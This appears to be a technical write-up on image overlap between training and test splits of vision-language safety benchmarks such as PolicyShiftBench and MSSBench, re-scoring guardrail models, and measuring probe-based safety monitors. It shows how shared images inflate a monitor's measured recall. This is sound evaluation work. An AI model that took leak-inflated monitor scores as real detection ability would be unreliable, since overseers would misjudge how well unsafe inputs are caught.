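When Zhang and colleagues kept both records of a pair in the same split, the image-only probes necessarily scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because each photograph in the test set appeared once with each label. Probes that also used the prompt still had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99, because the wording of these prompts is enough to predict the label.

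### When one policy's label determines another's

PolicyShiftBench falls between these two extremes. Of its 265 images, 262 have both "block" and "pass" labels, so memorising one answer per image would help a model little. But the policies are written rules that draw on a common set of facts, and some of the rules are logically linked.

The "Social Media Sharing" policy in the Adaptive split blocks any image that shows an identity document, bank card, phone number or address. If a holiday photograph passes, it shows neither a document nor a card, so "Secure Data Entry", the held-out policy for identity checks at a bank, must block it. A block under "Social Media Sharing" is less informative, because the image might show only a phone number.

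In the text category, any image blocked under "Hate Speech Filter" must also be blocked under the held-out "Anti-Spam" policy. The first policy blocks hate speech, profanity and sexual advertising, and the second blocks all of these as well as scam wording and web links.

The rule catalogue that Song and colleagues published contains at least one such link in every category:

| Category | If the label under an Adaptive policy is | then the label under a held-out policy is |
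|---|---|---|
| Nudity | pass under "Family Safe" | pass under "Medical & Educational" |
| Violence | pass under "School & Kids" | pass under both held-out policies |
| Regulated goods | pass under "Global Family Friendly" | pass under "Regional Permissive" |
| Brands and copyright | pass under "Commercial Clean" | pass under "Creative Assistant" |
| Culture and religion | pass under "Global Universal Safety" | pass under all three held-out policies |
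| Privacy | pass under "Social Media Sharing" | block under "Secure Data Entry" |
| Text | block under "Hate Speech Filter" | block under "Anti-Spam" |

These links follow from the published rules for single categories, and Song and colleagues don't report them as a finding. The links always hold for identical images, because both labels come from the same stored answers, even if those answers are wrong. They are less certain for near-copies, because the annotating models may have answered differently for each file.

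The links between labels are weaker when a prompt combines seven policies. A "pass" shows that the image passed every policy, but a "block" doesn't show which policy was responsible. If we know that one policy blocks the image in the held-out record, the label must be "block". If we only know that the image passes one policy, any of the other six might still block it.

The privacy link still holds after both changes. Both Adaptive privacy policies block identity documents and bank cards, so if a shared image passes in any Adaptive record with either policy, every Shift record that includes "Secure Data Entry" must be a block. The text link works only for someone who knows that the text policy was the reason for the Adaptive block. PolicyShiftBench's answers for blocked images name a violated category, so that information is sometimes available. The other five links only rule out one possible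 reason for blocking the Shift record.

The number of Shift records the privacy link covers depends on how Song and colleagues filled the prompts. "Secure Data Entry" is the only privacy policy among the 12 held-out policies. If all seven policies in a Shift prompt came from those 12, every Shift prompt would include "Secure Data Entry", and all 500 passing records would have to show an identity document or a bank card.

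The published scores make this unlikely. Qwen3.5-2B, a general-purpose model, got every blocked Shift record wrong, but it got 96.8 percent of the nudity records right and none of the privacy records. Nearly all the nudity records must therefore be passes, and few of their pictures are likely to show bank cards. The privacy link probably covers closer to the 150 Shift records in the privacy category, and only those that use shared images.

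PolicyShiftGuard shows no sign of having benefited from the link. The 7B model was right on only 15.3 percent of the Shift split's privacy records. The Qwen3.5-2B result suggests that almost all of these records are labeled "block", so a model that always answered "block" would have done far better.

### What the Policy Shift Score can and can't detect

Song and colleagues designed the Policy Shift Score (PSS) to expose models that judge the image and ignore the policy. For the group of records with image x and target category c, let F(x, c) be the set of pairs whose correct labels differ. The score of the group is

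s(x, c) = (pairs in F(x, c) with both answers right) / |F(x, c)|,

and PSS is the average of s(x, c) over all groups that have at least one pair.

Suppose the wine photograph has four records in the cultural category, two labeled block and two labeled pass. Matching each block with each pass gives four pairs. A model that gets both blocks and one pass right has an accuracy of 75 percent on these records, but it gets both records right in only two of the four pairs, so the group scores 50 percent. Each group has the same weight in the average, regardless of its number of records.

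Any rule that uses only the image gives the same answer to all four records in a group, so it gets one record right and one wrong in every pair and has a PSS of zero. This includes a rule built by memorising each image's most common label. Blocking everything also has a PSS of zero, though on a balanced split its accuracy is 50 percent and its F1 is 66.7. (F1 combines the share of blocks that are correct with the share of violations that are blocked.) Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores close to the block-everything rule on the Adaptive split, with 50.0 percent accuracy, an F1 of 65.9 and a PSS of 2.0.

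But PSS doesn't rule out help from shared images. A model that has memorized that a photograph contains wine can apply each policy to that fact and get both sides of a pair right without detecting the wine again. Training labels can supply such facts even if they never mention wine. If an image passes under "Global Family Friendly" and fails under "Strict Wellness", and nothing else in the two prompts differs, it must contain either alcohol or medicine outside a laboratory or classroom. A table of stored facts combined with the published rules would reproduce every label in the benchmark and score 100.

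PSS may also be unable to detect the privacy link, because nudity, privacy and text have only one held-out policy each. If a record's label follows the policy for its target category, no image can have both labels within any of these categories, so 294 of the 1,000 Shift records never enter a pair.

That would explain why PolicyShiftGuard-7B has a PSS of 70.4 on the Shift split, slightly higher than its accuracy of 69.9 percent, even though PSS requires two right answers at a time. Without the 150 privacy records, its accuracy would be 79.5 percent. A leak through "Secure Data Entry" would therefore change accuracy and F1 but probably not PSS.

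### Lookup baselines

A lookup baseline tests, without running a guardrail, whether the labels in one split would help on the other. A script uses the groups of matching images and the labels from the split that people have learned from to predict the labels of shared images in the other split. It should report how many records it covers as well as how many it gets right, because a lookup that is always right but covers 2 percent of the records can't change the total score much.

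The simplest version predicts the most common stored label for each image. It would be right every time on MSSBench, where the labels never change, and wrong every time on the MOSSBench pairs, where they reverse. Accuracy well below half is therefore as much a warning as accuracy well above it. When accuracy is that low, predicting the opposite label shows how much a model could gain by exploiting the reversal.

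For linked policies, the script needs the policy names and the rules. It works out what each stored label implies for each held-out policy, and returns a label only when the rules allow just one. In PolicyShiftBench, it would return "block" for a shared image under "Secure Data Entry" if the image had passed under "Social Media Sharing". The script should use the label of the whole record, plus the violated category if the training answers include one, because a model would have learned from these.

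Each lookup also needs a baseline that uses the policy but no stored labels. Almost every privacy record in the Shift split appears to be a block, so the rule-based lookup would score well there, but always answering "block" under that policy does about as well. Only the lookup's improvement over this baseline counts as leakage from the other split.

To detect leaked facts, the script can store the attribute answers for each shared image and apply the held-out policies to them. In PolicyShiftBench, this would always give the correct label because of how the benchmark is built, so the test is informative only if the script keeps just the facts that follow from the training labels.

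The results are imprecise when few images are shared. PolicyShiftBench has 112 records of 17 shared images, but records of the same image aren't independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 17. If the lookup guessed once per image, its accuracy would fall between about 26 and 74 percent in 95 percent of cases.

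## How much shared images have changed reported scores

Zhang and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on two splits of MSSBench. The probe caught 88.0 percent of the unsafe test records on the split that separates requests, where training and test share many images, but only 29.9 percent on the split that separates images, where they share none. Leakage from the shared images explains much of that drop, but the new split also changed other things.

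### The same monitors on two splits

The experiment uses two open vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. Zhang and colleagues left both models unchanged and recorded their internal states as they read an image and a request, before they wrote any answer. A linear probe turns a state h into a score,

s = w · h + b,

where h is the average state over the image's tokens (the pieces into which the model divides a picture), and w and b are weights fitted to the labels of the training records. They tried four layers of each model and kept the one that did best on the training split.

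Both splits divide the records 60/20/20 into training, calibration and test sets, one by prompt text and the other by image file. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of the safe calibration records exceed, and recall is the share of unsafe test records that score above it.

The alternative to the ordinary probe is to run the model a second time, with the image and request wrapped in safety instructions, and train a second probe on the state from that run. Both monitors therefore learn from the training labels. On Qwen, the extra run takes 95.8 milliseconds per request, compared with 0.23 milliseconds for the ordinary probe.

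| Benchmark and split | Model | Probe AUROC | Probe recall | Probe false positives | Safety-pass recall | Safety-pass false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench, by request | Qwen | 0.9820 | 88.0% | 2.6% | 76.1% | 9.4% |
| MSSBench, by image | Qwen | 0.8990 | 29.9% | 2.2% | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| MSSBench, by request | SmolVLM2 | 0.9829 | 88.9% | 2.6% | 35.0% | 7.7% |
| MSSBench, by image | SmolVLM2 | 0.8840 | 40.3% | 6.7% | 26.0% | 3.3% |
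| VSCBench, by request | Qwen | 0.8834 | 51.6% | 5.4% | 60.2% | 5.9% |
| VSCBench, by image | Qwen | 0.8900 | 41.3% | 3.0% | 52.9% | 2.4% |
| VSCBench, by request | SmolVLM2 | 0.8144 | 34.4% | 5.9% | 15.1% | 4.8% |
| VSCBench, by image | SmolVLM2 | 0.8756 | 34.9% | 2.4% | 10.1% | 5.4% |

In MSSBench's request-grouped split, 58.5 percent of records share an image with a record on the other side. The Qwen probe detected 103 of the 117 unsafe test records in this split, or 88.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 81 to 93 percent). Chance alone can't explain a fall from there to 29.9 percent. A second run that hashed the prompts without normalizing them gave 84.0 percent, so small changes in the request-grouped split move the result by a few points.

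The AUROC fell much less, from 0.9820 to 0.8990, because it averages over all thresholds. Recall at a low false-positive rate fell further because it depends on how many unsafe records score above nearly all of the safe ones, and a developer who looked only at AUROC would miss most of that drop.

The overlap also changed which monitor looked better on Qwen. With shared images, the probe caught 88.0 percent of unsafe records and the safety-prompted pass caught 76.1 percent, even though the pass had more false positives, which should have helped its recall. Without shared images, the pass caught 55.8 percent and the probe caught 29.9 percent. A developer who saw only the request-grouped results would have chosen the probe, which seemed better and used about 400 times less compute, and would then have caught roughly half as many unsafe records on new images. The AUROC ranking also reversed,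 but the pass's lead on new images was small (0.9129 against 0.8990).

On SmolVLM2, the probe won on both splits, but its lead in recall shrank from 54 points to 14.

The probe probably gained more from the overlap because it uses the states of the image tokens. These can't depend on the request, because the image comes before it in the input. So when a test record shares an image with a training record, the probe gets almost exactly the input it was fitted on, with the same label. The safety-prompted pass uses the state at the end of the prompt, which changes with the request.

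### How much of the fall is leakage

VSCBench has only 2.0 percent overlap under request grouping, so it gives some idea of how much changing the split affects scores when there is little leakage. The Qwen probe's recall still fell from 51.6 to 41.3 percent, while its AUROC rose slightly from 0.8834 to 0.8900.

The threshold accounts for this fall in recall. The target false-positive rate was 5 percent on both splits, but the actual rate on the test records was 5.4 percent on one and 3.0 percent on the other. If the scores of safe and unsafe records were normally distributed with the same spread, those AUROCs and false-positive rates would give recalls of 53 and 44 percent, close to the measured values.

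SmolVLM2's recall on VSCBench hardly changed, but its AUROC rose by 0.06, possibly because a different layer was chosen. Its four layers had AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.87 on the request-grouped split, and new training records can change which one is chosen.

The threshold can't explain the MSSBench results. Qwen's false-positive rate was nearly the same on both splits. SmolVLM2's rose from 2.6 to 6.7 percent, which should have increased its recall, but recall fell by almost 49 points.

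Even so, recognition of individual test images doesn't account for the whole fall. Most MSSBench images have exactly two requests, and each request has a 60 percent chance of going into training. About 60 percent of the test records should therefore have an image that the probe has already learned from. If the Qwen probe had caught all of the unsafe records among these and 29.9 percent of the rest, its recall would have been

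0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 29.9 = 72 percent.

The actual figure was 88.0 percent, so the probe must also have done much better on the unfamiliar images than under the image-disjoint split. By this estimate, it caught at least 70 percent of them.

The first of two likely reasons is that the request-grouped training split contains more distinct images. An image with two requests has two chances to be included, so its chance of being in training at least once is 1 − 0.4² = 84 percent, compared with 60 percent under the image-disjoint split. A probe that uses only images therefore trains on about 485 distinct images instead of 347.

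The other reason is that calibration records also share images with training. A probe that has learned to treat a photograph as safe will give it an unusually low score, and many low scores among the safe calibration records lower the threshold. The lower threshold helps the probe catch unsafe records of every kind, including those with new images. This effect still comes from the overlap, whereas the first reason is an ordinary benefit of more varied training data.

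The published scores don't separate these effects from the effect of memorized test images. Separating them would require comparing a single fitted probe's scores on test records whose images also appear in the training data with its scores on the other test records.

The image-disjoint result may also be too high as a measure of scene understanding. Barrios and Barrios trace MSSBench's image-size cue to its use of photographs from COCO, a standard research collection, for the safe images and web search results for the unsafe ones. A probe could learn to tell the two sources apart and use that difference to classify new images.

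### Duplicates in ordinary image classification

Researchers had measured the effect of shared images on classifiers years earlier. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all tiny photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) found the nearest training image for every test image and inspected the closest pairs by hand. They found that 286 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set.

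ResNet-110, a common image classifier, made no errors on the CIFAR-10 duplicates, compared with an error rate of 5.3 percent on the full test set. For CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9 percent on the duplicates and 26.1 percent on the full test set.

Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates, and a smaller number of repeats within each test set, with new images from the collection that CIFAR came from. They tested six networks on the original and revised test sets without retraining them. The average error rate rose by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The networks kept the same ranking on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 two networks that had been 0.01 points apart swapped places.

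Because the networks stayed fixed, the effect of the duplicates follows from a simple identity. Let s be the share of test images that also occur in training, and let A_all, A_shared and A_new be a model's accuracy on the whole test set, on the shared images and on the remaining images. Then

A_all − A_new = s × (A_shared − A_new).

Duplicates make up 8.9 percent of the CIFAR-100 test set. ResNet-110's accuracy is 97.1 percent on the duplicates and about 71.7 percent on the rest, so the duplicates add about 2.3 points to its score. Its error rate rose by more than that, 3.2 points, when the duplicates were replaced, because the replacement images were harder than average.

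The replacements matter even more on CIFAR-10. Removing the duplicates would have raised ResNet-110's error rate by about 0.15 percentage points, but replacing them raised it by 0.51. The published figures imply an error rate of roughly 16 percent or more on the 325 replacement images, about three times the rate on the unchanged ones. The increases Barz and Denzler report are therefore somewhat larger than memorized duplicates alone would cause.

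*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports much smaller effects. CLIP was tested on datasets whose labels it had not been trained on, and the paper compares its accuracy on each whole dataset with its accuracy on only the images that were not found in its training data. The median overlap was 2.2 percent, and the two accuracies differed by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets.

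The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs with 12.1 percent overlap. Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, had the largest overlap, at 21.5 percent, but the gain was only 0.2 points. By the identity above, CLIP was more accurate on the overlapping images than on the others by about 5 points for Birdsnap and 1 point for Country211. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the difference was 25 points. CLIP's training captions come from the web and often don't name the species or the country, so it could have trained on a photograph without learning the answer.

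The CLIP paper cautions that its detector misses some duplicates and that the overlapping images may be easier or harder than the rest for reasons unrelated to the overlap. On Kinetics-700, a set of video clips, accuracy appeared to be 20 percent lower on the overlapping part, which the paper attributes to this kind of difference in difficulty.

*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) describes a family of classifiers first trained on the 300-million-image JFT-300M collection. Their scores also barely changed when near-duplicates were removed from several test sets after training.

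More recent work has found larger overlaps, though not always a clear effect on scores. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents and found that 35.2 percent of its test images had a duplicate or near-duplicate in training. They also found that about 10.5 percent of the documents had wrong labels. After they fixed these and other defects together, the 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher. Removing duplicates normally lowers accuracy and correcting labels normally raises it, so we can't tell from the combined result how much the duplicates contributed.

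Overlap can also make a test on a second dataset look like independent evidence. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) reports that models transferred almost perfectly between several collections of grape-leaf photographs. This is partly because every grape image in one collection, PlantVillage, also appears in another, New Plant Diseases. A separately collected Portuguese dataset had no exact duplicates in the others.

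### Images from the same patient

The largest effects are in medical imaging. A brain scan consists of many parallel slices, and neighbouring ones look very similar. If a developer splits the slices at random, the model trains on some slices of a person's brain and is tested on others. The slices are not copies, but the model can recognise the person from them and so get the diagnosis right, because every slice from one person has the same diagnosis.

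Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three neural networks to recognize Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease. They used fivefold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, and divided the data either by person or by MRI slice. The ranges below cover the three networks.

| Dataset | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
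|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Small samples of OASIS | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| ADNI (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| PPMI (Parkinson's) | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Versilia (Parkinson's) | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

The last row is the strongest evidence of leakage in these studies. Yagis and colleagues gave each person a random diagnosis, so the scans contained nothing that could predict it for someone new. Accuracy was about 50 percent, as expected by chance, when the data were split by person, but about 95 percent when they were split by slice. The networks could reach 95 percent only by recognizing people from training. A more difficult test set or a different threshold could not produce that gap.

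The other rows are harder to interpret because the networks overfitted heavily when the data was split by person. Yagis and colleagues note that better control of overfitting might have raised the scores from that split and narrowed the gap.

Having fewer people in the dataset can make the problem worse. With 34 people instead of 200, accuracy on new people fell, as expected with less training data, but the slice-level score rose to 99 percent. A developer who saw only the slice-level score would think the smaller dataset was better.

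Other medical datasets show the same pattern. One version of a widely used set of retinal scans had 92 percent overlap between its training and test sets, and the next version had none. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* reports that a model's score dropped from the first version to the second. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart scans, compares published papers and finds that those testing on random images usually report accuracies above 95 percent, while those testing on patients not used in training report 60 to 90 percent. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment on one dataset because the papers also differ in their tasks and models.

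The practice has continued. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that about 31 percent of the studies it covers used slices or patches of scans. Few of the studies that used these with convolutional networks reported splitting the data by person. A common malaria benchmark has 27,558 images of blood cells from about 200 patient slides. Its file names identify the slide, but *MalariaNet* notes that developers usually split the cells at random.

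### Why some effects are large and others small

The studies differ in how much of the test set overlaps with training and in what the model learned from the overlapping images.

| Case | Test items affected | What the model learned from the overlap | Fall in score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, split by slice | Nearly all | The test label | 25 to 55 points of accuracy |
| MSSBench, Qwen probe | About 60% | The test label | 58 points of recall |
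| CIFAR-100, average of six networks | 9% | The test label | 2.7 points of accuracy |
| CIFAR-10, average of six networks | 3% | The test label | 0.4 points of accuracy |
| Birdsnap, CLIP | 12% | A web caption | 0.6 points of accuracy |
| Country211, CLIP | 22% | A web caption | 0.2 points of accuracy |

The score changes in the first two rows come from models retrained on a new split, so they reflect more than leakage. The other four rows each compare a fixed model's scores on different test sets.

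The identity in the CIFAR example shows that a fixed model's gain can't exceed s, the share of affected records, so 2 percent overlap adds at most 2 points to accuracy. The gain also depends on how well the model does on images or people it hasn't seen. A network that already classifies about 95 percent of new CIFAR-10 images correctly has little to gain from memorizing the rest. On the Parkinson's scans, accuracy on new people was close to guessing, so memorization could add about 50 points.

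The two largest effects also involve repeated labels, because a person's diagnosis is the same on every slice, just as an MSSBench image's label is the same under every request. In the MOSSBench pairs, where the labels reverse, the overlap lowered scores instead.

Finally, the model has to learn the labels of the shared images, or something that reveals them. CLIP had trained on more than a fifth of the Country211 images but gained almost nothing. On MSSBench, Barrios and Barrios fitted a classifier to the image files' size, format and compression quality, and it had an AUROC of 0.879. They also tested existing vision-language models without fitting them to the benchmark. Padding every image to the same dimensions removed the size cue, but the two models that ranked the images best lost only 0.013 and 0.006 in AUROC because they had not learned to use the cue.

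None of the large effects is a good precedent for the 17 images that PolicyShiftBench's two test splits share. The models in the brain-scan and MSSBench experiments learned the labels of the overlapping images during training, but PolicyShiftGuard did not.

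## How to re-score a model without the shared images

There are two ways to find out how a model does without shared images. Re-scoring keeps the same model, drops the test records with shared images, and recomputes the score from the remaining answers. Re-splitting divides the data again so that no image is in both the training and test sets, then trains and tests a new model on the new split.

### Choosing between re-scoring and re-splitting

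Re-scoring measures how an existing model performs on images outside the overlap, which is what a company that wants to deploy PolicyShiftGuard-7B needs to know. Re-splitting the data can't help the company because it replaces the model with a different one. It does suit a researcher who wants to know whether linear probes make good safety monitors, since any probe fitted to clean data can be used to test the method.

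Re-scoring also takes much less compute than retraining. Song and colleagues tested PolicyShiftGuard-7B on all 2,000 records in 12 to 13 minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Training took 1.7 hours for the first stage and 41 minutes for the second on four of these GPUs, so retraining the model takes roughly 45 times as much GPU time as testing it. Anyone who has saved the model's answers can re-score it without a GPU.

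Refitting a probe takes far less compute, because the large model stays frozen and the same saved internal states work for every split. Zhang and colleagues extracted the image states of 64 samples in four different batch arrangements and got bit-identical results, so the saved states don't depend on batching.

Re-scoring is enough for PolicyShiftBench's 17 shared images, since the model never trained on them. It also works when a modest share of the test images are also in the training set, as in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because thousands of test images remain that are not.

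Re-scoring without the shared images fails when removing the overlap leaves too few images to test on. In the brain-scan experiments of Yagis and colleagues, a random split by slice put slices from nearly every person in both the training and test sets. Dropping the test slices of people seen in training would have left almost no test set.

Re-scoring also falls short when the overlap affects the calibration records as well as the test records. In MSSBench's request-grouped split, about 60 percent of test records have an image that the probe trained on, so a re-score would keep only about 47 of the 117 unsafe test records. It would also keep only about 48 of the roughly 120 safe calibration records, and the threshold for a 5 percent false-positive rate would then depend on the two or three highest scores among them. Splitting the data again by image gives a usable calibration set, but a re-score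 would still provide the missing comparison between test images the probe had trained on and those it hadn't.

Neither method helps if developers chose the model by its test scores. Removing 17 images from the Shift split doesn't undo a choice that the other 135 images also influenced. The developers would have to choose again using separate images, then test the model on records they didn't use to choose it.

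### Which records to drop

Removing the shared images from either split makes the two splits image-disjoint, but it cleans only the score of the split that loses them.

Dropping the shared records from the Shift split suits a claim about held-out policies. It leaves 135 images in that split and doesn't change the Adaptive score. This is the right choice if developers looked at Adaptive scores while building the model and want to report a Shift score on images that played no part in development.

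Dropping the shared records from the Adaptive split leaves 113 images there and keeps all 1,000 Shift records. This suits developers who tuned on the Shift split and want a cleaner Adaptive score. The Shift score would still be 69.9 percent.

Comparing the two scores requires dropping the shared-image records from both splits. PolicyShiftGuard-7B does 16.4 points worse on the Shift split than on the Adaptive split. If the 17 images happen to be easy, removing them from the Shift split alone would widen this gap even if the model treated every image independently. Averaging the two scores also requires dropping the records from both splits, since the average would otherwise combine one cleaned score with one uncleaned score.

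When the training and test splits share images, re-scoring can only exclude the test records that contain them. Deleting an image from the training files has no effect on a model that has already learned from it.

### Computing the three scores

Re-scoring requires one complete set of the model's answers, saved with the record identifiers, the raw output and the decision that the scoring script extracted from it. Filtering these saved answers avoids running the model again on the smaller test, which could change the score for reasons unrelated to the removed images. When Song and colleagues repeated their evaluations, both PolicyShiftGuard models gave the same scores to one decimal place, but the F1 of Qwen3.5-2B on the Adaptive split had a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs.

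Some answers may not follow the required format, and the script needs to handle them the same way in every subset. The published category scores suggest that Song and colleagues left such answers out. No whole number of correct answers out of 66 gives Qwen3.5-2B's score of 96.8 percent on nudity in the Shift split, but 61 out of 63 does. Leaving these answers out would raise the score of a model that fails to answer difficult records, so the number of unreadable answers should appear next to the score.

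The next step is to mark every record whose image belongs to a group that occurs in both splits. This includes records with near-copy images and records whose labels seem impossible to guess. The script should match records by identifier, because matching by row order can attach the marks to the wrong answers without an error message.

A deliberately broken copy of the data is a good test of the matching. Zhang and colleagues wrote a check that each row of saved model states belonged to the sample it named, then ran it on 12 files and a scrambled version of each. The check accepted all 12 originals and rejected all 12 scrambled copies. The check itself needed testing because an earlier version had rejected correctly aligned files.

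The script then calculates the score on the full split, on the shared images, and on the remaining images, with the same code each time. An invented result for PolicyShiftGuard-7B on the Shift split would look like this, assuming 112 records with shared images:

| Records | Images | Number of records | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full split | 152 | 1,000 | 699 | 69.9% |
| Shared images | 17 | 112 | 84 | 75.0% |
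| Image-disjoint | 135 | 888 | 615 | 69.3% |

The last two rows should add up to the first in every column except accuracy. If only the last row is reported, readers can't see how few images the comparison uses, or tell whether a small change in accuracy came from similar accuracy on both parts or from a very small overlap.

### PolicyShiftGuard's main results

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two sizes, from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first training stage teaches the model to answer under varying policies. The second uses pairs of prompts with the same image and risk category, where one policy blocks the image and the other allows it. Part of the training objective rewards the model for giving the image a higher unsafe score under the blocking policy.

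The table compares the models with three others: one of their starting points, a much larger model from the same family, and GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before it decides.

| Model | Adaptive accuracy | Shift accuracy | Adaptive F1 | Shift F1 | Adaptive PSS | Shift PSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 50.7 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.2 | 58.0 | 61.7 | 37.1 | 32.1 | 22.6 |
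| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.1 | 52.3 | 63.6 | 54.7 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6 | 61.1 | 85.6 | 47.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

Averaged over the two splits, the 7B model has an F1 of 76.9 and a PSS of 72.1, compared with 20.6 and 4.8 for the model it started from. The paired training seems to matter a great deal, because the 7B model's average F1 was only 59.2 without the part of the objective that compares the two prompts.

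Song and colleagues also tested the 7B model on two outside benchmarks. It had an F1 of 64.1 on UnSafeBench, which applies a fixed definition of unsafe images, and 61.7 on SafeEditBench, where the score is an average of the F1 for safe and unsafe images. Removing the 17 shared images from PolicyShiftBench would not change either result.

### Bounds without the model's answers

The published accuracy limits what a re-score could find, even before anyone obtains the individual answers. The identity from the CIFAR example can be solved for the accuracy on the remaining images. If S is the full accuracy, f is the share of records that use shared images, and S_shared is the accuracy on those records, then

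S_disjoint = (S − f × S_shared) / (1 − f).

S_shared must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in 1 gives the lowest possible disjoint accuracy, and putting in 0 gives the highest. (If a result falls below 0 or above 1, the bound is simply 0 or 1.)

For PolicyShiftGuard-7B on the Shift split, S is 0.699, and the earlier estimate of 112 affected records puts f at about 0.112. The model would then have a disjoint accuracy of at least

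(0.699 − 0.112) / 0.888 = 66.1 percent

and at most

0.699 / 0.888 = 78.7 percent.

The ends of this range are unlikely because the model would have to get every shared record right or every one wrong. If its accuracy on the shared images under the held-out policies were 86.3 percent, the same as on the whole Adaptive split, its accuracy on the records without shared images would be 67.8 percent.

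These bounds support some of the published comparisons. PolicyShiftGuard-7B beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 19.2 points on the Shift split, and at the estimated f it would still lead by at least 9.0 points without the shared images. Its accuracy would also still be lower on the Shift split than on the Adaptive split. The estimate of f for the Adaptive split is 17/130, or 0.131, which puts the model's disjoint accuracy there between 84.2 and 99.3 percent. The lower end of that range is 5.5 points above the highest possible disjoint accuracy on the Shift split.

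### The lead of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview

Song and colleagues report that PolicyShiftGuard-7B beats Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, a general-purpose model, in F1 and PSS averaged over the two splits. But Gemini is more accurate on the Shift split, at 78.3 percent against 69.9 percent.

The formula also applies to a difference between two models. If D is Gemini's lead on the full split and D_shared is its lead on the shared images, then

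D_disjoint = (D − f × D_shared) / (1 − f).

D_shared can be anything from −1, where only PolicyShiftGuard gets the shared records right, to 1, where only Gemini does. The results depend heavily on how many records the shared images have:

| Shift records with shared images | f | PolicyShiftGuard-7B's disjoint accuracy | Gemini's disjoint lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (the minimum) | 0.017 | 69.4–71.1% | 6.8 to 10.3 |
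| 50 | 0.050 | 68.3–73.6% | 3.6 to 14.1 |
| 112 (the estimate) | 0.112 | 66.1–78.7% | −3.2 to 22.1 |
| 200 | 0.200 | 62.4–87.4% | −14.5 to 35.5 |

At the estimated f, the bound doesn't show which model is better on the disjoint images. A lead can reverse only if f is larger than the lead, and here f is about 11.2 percent of records while Gemini leads by 8.4 points. If the 17 shared images have fewer than about five records each, Gemini stays ahead whatever the answers were. An exact count of those records in the test file could therefore be enough to show which model is better, but not by how much.

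The category scores show why the reversal isn't just a theoretical possibility. Multiplying each published accuracy by the number of records gives these counts:

| Category in the Shift split | Records | PolicyShiftGuard-7B correct | Gemini correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 66 | 63 | 59 |
| Violence | 169 | 130 | 105 |
| Regulated goods | 113 | 82 | 103 |
| Brands and copyright | 169 | 136 | 95 |
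| Culture and religion | 255 | 206 | 212 |
| Privacy | 150 | 23 | 138 |
| Text | 78 | 59 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 699 | 782 |

(Gemini's text score fits 70 correct out of 77, so one of its answers was probably unreadable.)

Gemini's whole lead comes from privacy, where it got 115 more records right than PolicyShiftGuard-7B. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 32 more right across the other six categories. If all 112 shared records were privacy records and each model had its usual privacy accuracy on them, both models would score about 77 percent without them. If none of the shared records concerned privacy, removing them would increase Gemini's lead to about 10 points. So removing the shared records could change the comparison considerably by changing the mix of categories, even if neither model had gained anything from the overlap.

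Smaller differences are even less reliable. By the same calculation, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 689 Shift records right, ten fewer than PolicyShiftGuard-7B. In an ablation of the 3B model's first training stage, varying how the policies were presented raised average F1 from 64.6 to 65.8. Removing a tenth of the records could easily reverse differences of this size.

### Obtaining the missing answers

No one appears to have published PolicyShiftBench scores that exclude the 17 shared images. Song and colleagues report results by category and the variation between repeated runs, but no score for a subset without them. The model card for *PolicyShiftGuard-7B* doesn't include any scores.

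The card offers the model's weights for download, so anyone with a suitable GPU can produce new answers. A new run should first reproduce the published results. Matching the total of 699 correct Shift answers is a weak check, since different sets of answers could have the same total, but a run would be unlikely to match all seven category counts as well by accident. The prompt also needs some care, because the card shows answers that end with a short reason, while Song and colleagues trained the final models to give only the decision and, for a block, the category number.

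Gemini's answers are harder to recover. Google runs the model on its own servers and could change or withdraw a preview version, so a new run might not match the old one. Song and colleagues took the paper's example answers from their evaluation logs, so they still had the logs when they wrote it. If they published the logged decisions for the Shift split with record identifiers, readers could re-score both models exactly.

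### Recomputing F1

F1 doesn't follow the accuracy formula and has to be recalculated from counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of violations that the model blocks, FP the number of acceptable images it blocks, and FN the number of violations it passes. Acceptable images that it passes don't appear in the formula, so F1 depends on the ratio of violations to acceptable images.

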